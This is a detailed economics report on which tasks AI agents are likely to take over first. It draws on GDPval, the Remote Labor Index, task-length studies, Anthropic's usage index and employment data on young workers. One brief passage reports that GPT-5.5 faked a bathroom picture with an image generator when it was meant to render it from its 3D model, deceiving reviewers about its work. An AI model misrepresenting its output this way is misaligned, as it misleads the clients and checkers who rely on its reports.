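If a task costs $60 when a person does it and $2 when an agent attempts it, and the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, using the agent saves money as long as a mistake costs less than $1,160. Mislabeling a product photo costs far less than that, but a wrong dose of medicine can cost far more. People make mistakes too, so only the agent's additional mistakes should count against it.

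Steady work makes checking cheaper. An insurer with 10,000 similar forms a month could check 200 of them, and if four were wrong, it could expect roughly 2 percent of the rest to be wrong. At $3 a check, this would add 6 cents to the cost of each form. The joinery workshop can't learn much about next week's fitting from this week's, so it has to check every design. This gives the second condition of the hypothesis some support unrelated to keeping machines busy, although checking a sample works only where the firm can tolerate a few undetected mistakes.

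### Reviewing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on office work, measured how long checking takes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's, both unlabeled. For the 220 tasks in the public part of the test, a person needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes, worth $86.

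To estimate the saving, Patwardhan and colleagues add the cost of the AI's attempt, the cost of the review, and a person's full pay on tasks where the AI's version did not win. The table converts their ratios into dollars.

| Model | How often the AI won | Cost of an attempt | Cost with review and rework | Compared with $361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | 11% more |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | 5% less |
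| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | 11% less |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | 15% less |

GPT-5's attempt cost 1/474 of the professional's pay, but using it saved only 15 percent, and the saving would still have been 15 percent if the attempt had been free. Small gains in reliability were worth much more than a lower price. Telling GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them raised its success rate by 5 percentage points, which would save about $18 a task.

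All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better. At a success rate of 80 percent, the same calculation gives a saving of 56 percent. Even if an agent always succeeded, its work would still need the $86 review, which is about a quarter of what the person cost.

The calculation understates the saving in one way, because work can lose a comparison and still be good enough to use. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. If a person had to redo only those, the saving would rise to about 58 percent.

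But the calculation also ignores the harm from serious mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. The professionals rated about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, which is 2 percent of all tasks. If reviewers missed these mistakes and each did $20,000 of damage, the average harm per task would exceed the $361 cost of having a person do it. The tasks came with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, so a firm may also have to pay someone to write good instructions.

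### Whole freelance projects

The gap between agents and people is wider when the work is a whole project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours, while the averages were $632.60 and 28.9 hours. Three human judges compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

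In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work and missing parts in 36 percent. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate by July 2026 was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Some of the increase came from larger budgets and from having a second agent criticize the first one's work. Fable 5 was still first on the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* on July 23.

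Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate is probably higher now. A version of Google's Gemini 4 passed 45.9 percent of 122 tasks on a different test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The model's average score was 77.4 percent, which suggests that many of its failures were partly right. Such failures cost less if a person can repair the work instead of starting again. If a repair takes a quarter of the usual time, the combined cost limit for the attempt and the check rises from $30 to $52.50 for the $60 task with a 50 percent chance of success.

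The agents' budgets were large compared with what the freelancers charged. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. At a 15.8 percent chance of success, trying an agent on the average project saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $100. On a $200 project, the limit is $32. A check costs about $4 at the freelancers' average rate of $22 an hour, based on the average of 11.4 minutes that judges took in the original study. Most projects stayed below the $150 cap, so a client who tried Fable 5 on everything could have gained or lost money, depending on how much the model usually spent.

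The value of the projects an agent completes also matters. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects, which accounted for 1.2 percent of the total cost of all projects. If Fable 5's successes were similarly weighted toward cheaper projects, the $100 limit would fall by about half.

But a client doesn't have to try the agent on everything. Suppose an agent can design any logo but can't draw floor plans, and 16 of every 100 projects are logos. If each attempt costs $50, trying all 100 projects costs $312.50 per success, while trying only the logos costs $50. In 2025, agents were better at some kinds of work, including sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Agents can therefore be ready to take over some kinds of work even when their average success rate is low. A firm that buys the same kind of work every week soon learns whether agents can do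 it, which is another reason to expect them to displace steady work earlier.

An AI judge would make checking cheaper, but the one the Center for AI Safety built accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. At least 65 percent of the projects it accepted were therefore not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have come from its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. An AI grader for GDPval did better. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Checking may therefore become cheap for office documents before it does for 3D design.

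### Do agents fail more often on longer work?

In METR's software tests, agents fail much more often on longer tasks. If the same were true of all work, agents would take over short tasks first and long ones years later, and cost would affect the order less.

In the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken people longer, though there were so few successes that a moderate decline would be hard to see. Agents still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as writing down a piece of music by ear, but they finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. In GDPval, by contrast, the AI won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

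The broadest evidence is from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models written tasks based on more than 6,000 entries in O*NET. Workers with experience of each task then rated the answers, for more than 60,000 ratings in all. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without changes, and 60 percent did. Mertens and colleagues relate the chance of success, *p*, to the hours that a person needs, *T*:

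*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)*.

The slope, *β*, measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimate here is −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's data. The table applies both slopes to an agent that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Success with METR's slope | Success with the flatter slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 34% | 53% |
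| 100 hours | 15% | 47% |

If checking costs 24 percent of a person's pay, as in GDPval, the agent has to succeed a little more than 24 percent of the time to save money. It does so at all three task lengths with the flatter slope, but only on tasks shorter than about 28 hours with METR's slope.

The flat slope may come partly from the study's design. Each prompt included all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Much of the time in a week-long task goes to finding information and talking to people, which the model didn't have to do. METR's software tasks require many actions in a row, which is closer to what firms want from agents. The true slope for office work probably lies between this study's slope and METR's.

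Success rates also varied less between kinds of work than pay does. They ranged from 50 percent on legal tasks to 69 percent on the written parts of installation and repair work. A 50 percent chance of success on work that pays $60 an hour is worth more to a firm than a 69 percent chance on work that pays $30 an hour, because *p × h* is $30 for the first and about $21 for the second.

Mertens and colleagues find that AI is getting gradually better at almost everything, which they call a rising tide. In the alternative, a crashing wave, AI would quickly go from failing to succeeding at one narrow group of tasks after another. The best models' success rate is growing by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks of every length.

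The cost hypothesis is more likely to hold under a rising tide, because firms then have a backlog of tasks to choose from. A task becomes worth handing to an agent when the agent's success rate exceeds the combined cost of the attempt and the check, measured as a share of a person's pay for the task. If an attempt costs 3 percent of that pay and checking takes 40 percent of the working time, the agent has to succeed more than 43 percent of the time. If checking takes 70 percent, the threshold rises to 73 percent. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time at both tasks and improves by 10 points a year is already worth using for the first, but will not be for the second for more than a year. Labor could be the same share of the cost in both tasks, so a ranking by labor cost share alone would not show this difference.

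### Automating neighboring steps together

So far, this report has assumed that each task is checked separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a series of steps and let an agent carry out several in a row, using the output of each step in the next. They call such a run a chain, and a person checks only its final output. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. An agent could do the three middle steps, leaving the data scientist to check the draft.

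This can make a step worth automating even if it would not be on its own. Suppose fetching the data costs $20 by hand, and checking that it is the right data costs $19. The agent fetches the right data 90 percent of the time. Writing the report costs $80 by hand and $20 to check, and the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. A person redoes whatever fails, and the agent's own cost is negligible.

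| Who does the work | Average cost |
|---|---|
| A person does both steps | $100 |
| A person fetches the data and the agent writes the report | $56 |
| The agent does both, with a check after each | $57 |
| The agent does both, with one check at the end | $48 |

The firm should keep a person on the data if each step is checked separately, but hand both steps to the agent if there is one check at the end, even though the agent gets both right only 72 percent of the time. If the agent fetched the right data only 70 percent of the time, the chain would cost $64, and the person would keep that step.

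The model assumes that checking the report takes no longer when the agent has also fetched the data. This is doubtful because a polished report can hide bad data, as GPT-5.5's picture hid a bad 3D model. In the example, the chain loses its advantage if the final check costs $28 instead of $20.

Where a step sits in the day's work therefore affects when agents take it over. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background reading, drafts slides and writes examples in one block, so an agent could do all three before anyone checks the result. A tutor does similar things between exchanges with a student, and each exchange interrupts that sequence. Even if lecturing and tutoring had the same labor cost share and the same exposure, agents would take over more of the lecturer's preparation.

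To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with Anthropic's data on how people use its AI. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer steps where the exposed ones were scattered. Among similar steps in different occupations, those whose neighboring steps went to AI were more likely to go to AI too. This last comparison is the most convincing because it holds the kind of step roughly constant. But the researchers used a GPT model to estimate the order of the steps in each occupation, and it may have put similar steps together. The data also measure AI use, not displacement.

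Chains can make displacement sudden even if AI improves gradually. In the example, nothing changes for the person who fetches the data until the agent's success rate on that step passes 80 percent, when the firm gives the agent the whole step. The firm may then also replace several specialists with one person who oversees the chain.

### Jobs made of few tasks

In a chain, a task's position among its neighbors matters. The number of tasks in a job can matter too. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it lets the firm drop the job if it is the last task in the job still done by people, but if 19 others remain, the firm still needs someone to do them.

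Suppose a firm employs 100 people in the job at $60,000 each. If they spend all their time on the last remaining task, automating it saves $6 million a year and repays the $10 million in 20 months. If the task is instead one of 20 that take equal time, automating it saves $300,000 a year, and repayment takes 33 years.

Employer size also matters. A firm with 100 workers could turn the 5 percent saving into five fewer jobs, but a firm with one worker would still need that worker for 95 percent of the week and would probably save nothing. Agents should therefore displace people from narrow jobs well before broad ones at small employers. The number of tasks in a job matters less at large employers, because they can cut staff a few at a time.

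Automating part of a broad job can also make the worker more valuable. Imas uses a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker divides *H* hours equally among *n* tasks, and in the simplest version the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. If a machine takes over *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, output becomes

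*θ^k × (H / (n − k))^(n − k)*.

A worker who spends one hour on each of four tasks starts with an output of 1. If a machine does one task at the same quality, the worker can spend an hour and 20 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to 2.4. A gain this large assumes that a third more time makes work a third better, which is often false. If the gain were real but customers bought no more than before, the firm would need only 42 percent of its workers.

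Imas concludes that truck drivers may be at greater risk than management consultants, although exposure ratings usually put consultants higher. A long-haul driver's job is mostly one task, while a consultant researches, analyzes data, prepares slides, coordinates a team and looks after clients. Labor cost share would also put consultants first, since drivers account for only 44 percent of the cost of running a truck. Trucking is therefore a useful test of whether the number of tasks in a job can outweigh labor's share of its cost. The test depends on how finely one divides the work, because driving is one task only if steering, planning a route and dealing with a breakdown aren't counted separately.

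As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, the argument also implies that broad jobs could disappear suddenly. While many of a job's tasks remain to be automated, a firm has little reason to pay to automate just one. As other firms and AI developers solve those tasks, the job gets narrower, even if its title and pay stay the same. When only one or two tasks are left, the firm has a strong reason to automate them, and workers whose productivity had risen for years could lose their jobs within months.

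## Which tasks do firms hand to AI agents?

Calculations like these show which tasks firms would gain most from automating, but only usage data can show which ones they have started to automate. One detailed source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classifies how its customers use them.

### How Anthropic sorts the work

The September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses samples of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send work to Claude. Each API record is one prompt and Claude's response. The API records are the better guide to business use, though some come from products that companies build for the public.

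An AI model matches each record to the O*NET task it most resembles and labels how the user and Claude divided the work. Appel and colleagues count a record as automation if the user hands over a whole task, either with little back-and-forth or with feedback as needed. They count it as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing a draft with Claude, or asking Claude to check the user's own work.

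The index counts records, not hours of work or dollars of pay. If an agent fixes a program in 50 API calls, the job counts 50 times, while a contract review that takes Claude one call counts once. Anthropic (2026), using data from February 2026, notes that its programming agent, Claude Code, splits work into small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. The index therefore probably overstates how much of the work is programming.

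### Why programming leads

The table shows the share of records in five occupational categories in August 2025.

| Kind of task | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 44% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 10% |
| Arts, design and media | 8% | 5% |
| Education and library | 12% | 4% |
| Management | 3% | 3% |

Anthropic (2026) reported in January that computing had risen to 46 percent of API records and office work to 13 percent by November 2025. One in ten records involved fixing software errors. Anthropic interprets the growth in office work as firms automating email, document processing, customer records and scheduling, which resembles the work of the claims office. Use was also becoming more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 28 percent of API records in August, 32 percent in November and 33 percent in February.

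This ranking does not follow total pay by occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations employ about 4 percent of American workers, so even if they earned three times the average, they would receive only about 12 percent of all pay. Managers make up 7 percent of workers and are also well paid, but their tasks account for 3 percent of API records. Labor cost share does not explain the difference either, because pay is most of the cost of both programming and managing.

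Models are also good at programming, and it needs little setup because a firm usually keeps its code in one place where an agent can read it. By contrast, an agent planning how to sell to an important customer might need information that only the account executives have. Appel and colleagues found that tasks with 1 percent more input text had only 0.38 percent more output. At that rate, a task with ten times as much input would have about 2.4 times as much output. They suggest that firms may have to gather and organize a lot of information before they can use AI for complex work. Doing so is a setup cost, so programming's lead is compatible with both the cost hypothesis and the rival view.

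Anthropic's customers are also not typical of all firms. They adopted AI early and many write software, so another AI developer's records might show a different mix of tasks.

### How much do firms delegate?

In August 2025, 77 percent of Claude API records showed automation and 12 percent showed augmentation, while Claude.ai users split almost evenly between the two. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97 percent of API tasks, compared with 47 percent of Claude.ai tasks.

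The 77 percent figure does not measure displacement. If an insurer's software uses Claude to draft a letter and a clerk then corrects it in another program, the API record contains only the request and the draft. This looks like full delegation even though the clerk still does part of the task. Some records also come from the middle of a longer exchange, and a firm may use Claude for work that it never paid anyone to do.

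Anthropic found that automation's share of API records had fallen sharply by February 2026. Firms may have started to supervise Claude more closely, but the kind of traffic also changed as Claude Code grew, so the drop doesn't show that people went back to doing the tasks themselves.

How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. The newest edition of Anthropic's report, with data from spring 2026, compares Claude Code with its chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, about two-thirds of the difference in Claude's autonomy comes from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest comes from the different mix of things they make with it. A task can therefore look assisted in one product and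 automated in another, even when AI is equally capable of it in both.

### Is use moving toward lower-wage work?

If the price of AI determines which tasks firms automate, firms should start with well-paid tasks and move to lower-paid ones as the price falls. Anthropic estimates the value of a task as the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90.

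The fall happened mostly because people asked more simple questions, about things like sports results and the weather, and because some programming moved from Claude.ai to the API. Neither change involves firms automating lower-paid work. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations. The method gives a question about a sports result the wage of the occupation whose tasks it most resembles, even though nobody would have paid for the answer.

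The average wage for the work in the API records has risen since Anthropic began tracking it, whereas the cost hypothesis predicts that it would fall as AI gets cheaper. The rise is weak evidence against the hypothesis because Claude Code adds so many records of programming, which is well paid. Researching potential customers and drafting sales emails to them, which is lower-paid work, at least doubled as a share of API records between November and February, but so did automated trading and market monitoring, which is better paid.

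### The September 2025 test of price

API customers pay by the token, so long tasks cost more than short ones. Appel and colleagues compared each task's average API cost with its share of API records to test whether cost affects which tasks businesses give to Claude.

Firms used AI agents most for expensive kinds of work. Computing tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but account for far more use. Across 22 occupational categories, a 1 percent higher average cost was associated with about 3 percent more use. Programming is expensive because it takes a lot of text, but firms choose it for reasons other than its high cost, which is enough to produce the pattern.

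Appel and colleagues then compared more similar tasks, including only those that appeared in both the API and Claude.ai samples. They controlled for the broad occupational category, for how chat users divided each task with Claude (the shares of the five patterns described earlier), and for cases in which privacy rules hid one of those shares. With these controls, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. A task that cost twice as much as a similar one would therefore have about 18 percent less use, and one that cost ten times as much would have about half as much use. Cost accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in use that the controls left unexplained.

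Appel and colleagues call the test preliminary. Every task faced the same prices per token, so the estimate compares long tasks with short ones and doesn't measure how customers would respond if the same task became cheaper. Customers may also use more tokens on valuable tasks, which would hide part of their response to cost, and the sample leaves out tasks that were too expensive for anyone to try. Anthropic sells the tokens, so it has a commercial interest in finding that customers care little about the price.

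### Capability or a small bill?

Appel and colleagues conclude that AI's capabilities and the value of automating a task matter more than the cost of using Claude. The finding about capabilities supports the rival view that firms use AI wherever it works. If they do, a difference of a few dollars in token cost should hardly affect what they use it for.

But the cost hypothesis also predicts that firms will respond weakly to a change in token costs when tokens cost much less than the worker. In METR's software tests, tokens cost about 3 percent as much as the worker, so doubling the token cost would lower the saving on $100 of pay only from $97 to $94. Even if firms cut their use in proportion to the saving, use would fall by only about 3 percent.

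The estimated response of 18 percent is larger than that, and is what this simple calculation would give if tokens cost about 15 percent as much as the worker. Claude may also be used less for longer tasks because they are harder for it, so the estimate doesn't establish the true ratio. But it does show that the weak response to price isn't evidence against the cost hypothesis. The test also leaves out the wages that AI replaces and the cost of setup, which are the main factors in the hypothesis.

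Customers' choice of model suggests that they give some weight to cost. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, costs more per token than the others. For every $10 increase in a task's hourly wage, Opus's share of use rises by 2.8 percentage points in the API and 1.5 points on Claude.ai. API customers may be saving Opus for work that justifies its price. However, well-paid tasks may also be harder, in which case customers would choose the more capable model even if all the models cost the same.

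Anthropic's newest edition finds a similar pattern in work conversations in chat and Cowork. Conversations about the best-paid third of work use about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors earn $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. If each conversation replaced the same amount of a person's time, the cost ratio would therefore be nearly the same for both jobs.

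Other occupations differ much more. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. On the same assumption, AI would replace more than 50 times as much pay per token in pharmacy. The assumption is probably wrong here, because a pharmacist may answer a question about a drug in a minute, while a data analysis may take an assistant all afternoon. Token counts can't show which tasks have the lowest cost ratios without data on how long each task takes a person.

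### Data that would separate the explanations

A price change with no change in the model would be a better test. The table shows two hypothetical tasks before and after token prices halve. AI does both tasks equally well.

| | Contract review | Product description |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one case | $60 | $5 |
| Cost of tokens before the price cut | $2 | $4 |
| Saving before the price cut | $58 | $1 |
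| Saving after the price cut | $59 | $3 |

The price cut hardly changes the saving on the contract but triples the saving on the product description. If cost matters to firms, AI use should grow mainly in tasks like the product description, where AI was only slightly cheaper than a person. If firms choose mainly by capability, AI use should change little after a price cut and jump when a better model arrives at the old price.

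Such price cuts are uncommon. Zhu found that the prices of existing models barely change. DeepSeek's price increase in August 2026 could test the effect of a higher price if the company published its customers' use by task before and after the increase.

Researchers would still learn little from a price change about the effects of setup costs or the volume of work. The Anthropic index has some of the data needed to test these effects, including wages, use and an estimate of how often Claude succeeds, although Claude makes that estimate itself. It lacks data on what firms spent on setup, how many cases each firm has, and which tasks firms considered and rejected. Anthropic publishes its data by task, so other researchers could add national figures on employment and pay and at least check whether use rises with the wage bill among tasks with similar success rates.

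### What developers build for agents

Many developers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software, to publish tools that let agents do tasks such as updating a customer's record or booking a meeting. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by researchers at the AI developer Cohere, counts about 696,000 tools in seven public directories in May 2026.

Cohere matched each tool to the nearest O*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out that task from start to finish. About 18,000 tools, or 2.6 percent, could. These tools covered 1,380 tasks, roughly 15 percent of those that software could perform. Over a thousand of the tools matched the same graphic design task, using software to generate images. Of the 923 occupations in the comparison, 419 had no agent tools.

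Agents may be able to do more work than the 2.6 percent figure suggests, because Cohere excluded tools that handle one step of a task, and an agent can use several such tools in a row. Most of the remaining tools that Cohere could group did recognizable work in smaller pieces than O*NET describes, or combined several O*NET tasks. Others helped agents operate, for example by managing their identities.

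Developers' choices fit the rival view fairly well. Experts' ratings of what AI can do predicted which occupations had tools, but workers' preferences about what to automate did not. Across 178 occupations, Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of tasks covered by tools. That leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained, so wages or volume could still have a substantial effect, though Cohere did not test either one.

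The kinds of tasks that tools cover within an occupation also suggest that coverage depends on what AI can do. In computing and healthcare, tools reach more of the specialized work, though the healthcare result rests on only five occupations. In law, they mostly cover routine tasks, even though automating specialized ones would probably save more in pay. Cohere's explanation is that specialized work is easier to automate when people already do it in software than when it is physical or involves dealing with other people.

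The count is biased against the cost hypothesis in one respect. The directories probably omit private tools that companies build for their own systems, such as an insurer's claims agent, and Cohere thinks these tools are more likely to handle back-office processes. Programmers also tend to build tools for themselves, and someone who publishes an open-source tool does not collect the wages its users save.

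Downloads are closer to actual use than counts of published tools, because a published tool may have no users. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied an earlier collection of 177,000 tools. Cohere reports that 67 percent of those tools were for software and information technology and that they received 90 percent of the downloads. The average software tool therefore had more than four times as many downloads as the average tool for other work. However, downloads do not show how many cases a tool handles or whether it replaces anyone's work.

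### Work once given to a colleague

A survey of workers comes closer to measuring displacement. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 Ipsos survey that asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common kinds of office work. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor.

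The order of the tasks depends on how one counts.

| Task | Use AI for it, among workers who do the task | AI replaced a coworker or contractor, among all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data | 46% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | 5.7% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | 5.3% |

Workers who maintain records are the least likely of the ten groups to use AI for their task, but record-keeping ranks third for work that AI has taken from other people. Designing software or computer systems has the highest rate of AI use, at 57 percent, but is not among the top three for work taken from others. One explanation is that many more people keep records than design software. Another is that people were more likely to hand record-keeping to a colleague in the first place. The survey therefore gives some support to the idea that displacement depends on how much of a task there is, even where AI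 use is less common, though it doesn't compare the tasks' wage bills.

The differences in the last column are small for a survey of this size, so the second and third tasks could easily swap ranks. Epoch AI questioned only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and not found more. The answers also don't show how much work moved to AI, because an employee who once asked a colleague to summarize a report counts the same as a manager who ended a large contract.

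Most AI use in the survey was partial. Even in software design, only 10 percent of workers said AI did all or nearly all of the task, and the figure was below 7 percent for the other nine tasks. Workers used 66 percent of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits. They reported saving time on 53 percent of the tasks where AI did most of the work and 37 percent of those where it only helped. But about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, which may mean instructing and correcting the AI took more time than it saved, or that people chose to work more thoroughly.

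### Industries and sizes of firms

Official surveys avoid the bias of sampling only one supplier's customers, but they count firms instead of tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks whether a business used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks. Appel and colleagues report that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025. The share was about 25 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about a tenth of that in hotels and restaurants.

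Hotels and restaurants have many workers doing the same tasks every day, so a ranking by volume would put much of their work near the top. But cooking and cleaning are physical work, which current AI agents can't do, and the pay is low. The gap between industries fits the rival view, but it also fits a cost hypothesis that takes wages into account. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), an August 2026 survey of workers, found that roughly half of those earning at least $100,000 used AI at least a few times a month, and that lower earners used it much less. High pay and computer work usually go together, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the explanations either.

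A survey by firm size, like the one Hubmer and Restrepo used, could show whether setup costs discourage small firms from using AI. But asking only whether anyone at a firm uses AI exaggerates the effect of size. Suppose each employee at every firm has a 1 percent chance of using AI in a given fortnight. A firm with five employees would have about a 5 percent chance of answering yes, and a firm with 500 would have about a 99 percent chance. To measure the effect of setup costs, the survey would have to ask what fraction of a specific task AI does and how many cases of that task the firm handles.

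### Large volumes and occasional questions

Interviews can show why firms chose a task, which surveys and usage records rarely do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that its economists conducted at 58 client companies. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), most uses of AI added value by increasing output, not by cutting costs. About half of those uses sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. New products had no earlier wage bill for AI to replace.

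The interviews also covered software that employees had built themselves with AI. Of about 100 such programs that the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated work people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing missing documents. Companies were spending less on contractors, especially those abroad. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the percentages don't apply to firms in general, and its customers may be reluctant to tell it about failures or layoffs.

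It is less clear whether this work has to be steady. In Anthropic's newest data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Shared computing capacity evidently handled this seasonal peak. But many of those users were probably doing their own taxes in a chat window, which needs no setup, so the peak does not show that firms would pay to set up an agent for seasonal work.

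Two of the interviewed companies show the difference that setup can make. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes one that used an agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. The cost hypothesis predicts that agents will displace this kind of task first, because nearly all of its cost is pay and the same rules apply to every document. The other company decided it could do without junior analysts after its executives began using AI to query its database themselves. Their questions may be irregular and varied, but once the AI has access to the database, each new question needs almost no further setup, so the company can save money even if an executive asks only one a month.

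## Where have workers been displaced, and does the order fit?

A company that can do without a document reviewer or a junior analyst may simply not hire one, and layoff counts won't include the missing job. Economists therefore compare how many people work in each occupation with how many would probably have worked there without AI.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

ADP handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers, so its records are large enough to follow small groups month by month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in AI-exposed occupations relative to other occupations. With records through June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 percent.

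They follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees and sort occupations into five groups, using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is therefore

*1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19*.

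The earlier 16 percent figure came from a method that adjusted for events affecting whole firms. Under the newer, simpler method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across all the firms.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left less often than before. Base pay in exposed jobs hardly changed relative to other occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.

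Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people divide work with Claude, and found that employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to it. In occupations one standard deviation above average in delegation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. Employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but it doesn't distinguish the cost hypothesis from the rival view, because people delegate a task only if AI can do it and the result is worth having.

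### The missing white-collar jobs

A broader estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The report's researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

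The size of the gap depends on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, about three-quarters of the gap would disappear. Employment counts, which don't depend on the trend, show that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The report also finds that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026. That share barely changed in the economy as a whole. This agrees with the payroll records, though the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

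### Interest rates, the pandemic and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so rates could explain the decline in AI-exposed occupations if those occupations were more sensitive to borrowing costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that they are generally less sensitive, because construction and similar work is very sensitive to interest rates but little exposed to AI. For 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates.

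That adjustment relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably account for the earlier part. Some of the 19 percent gap, which starts in November 2022, is therefore probably not due to AI.

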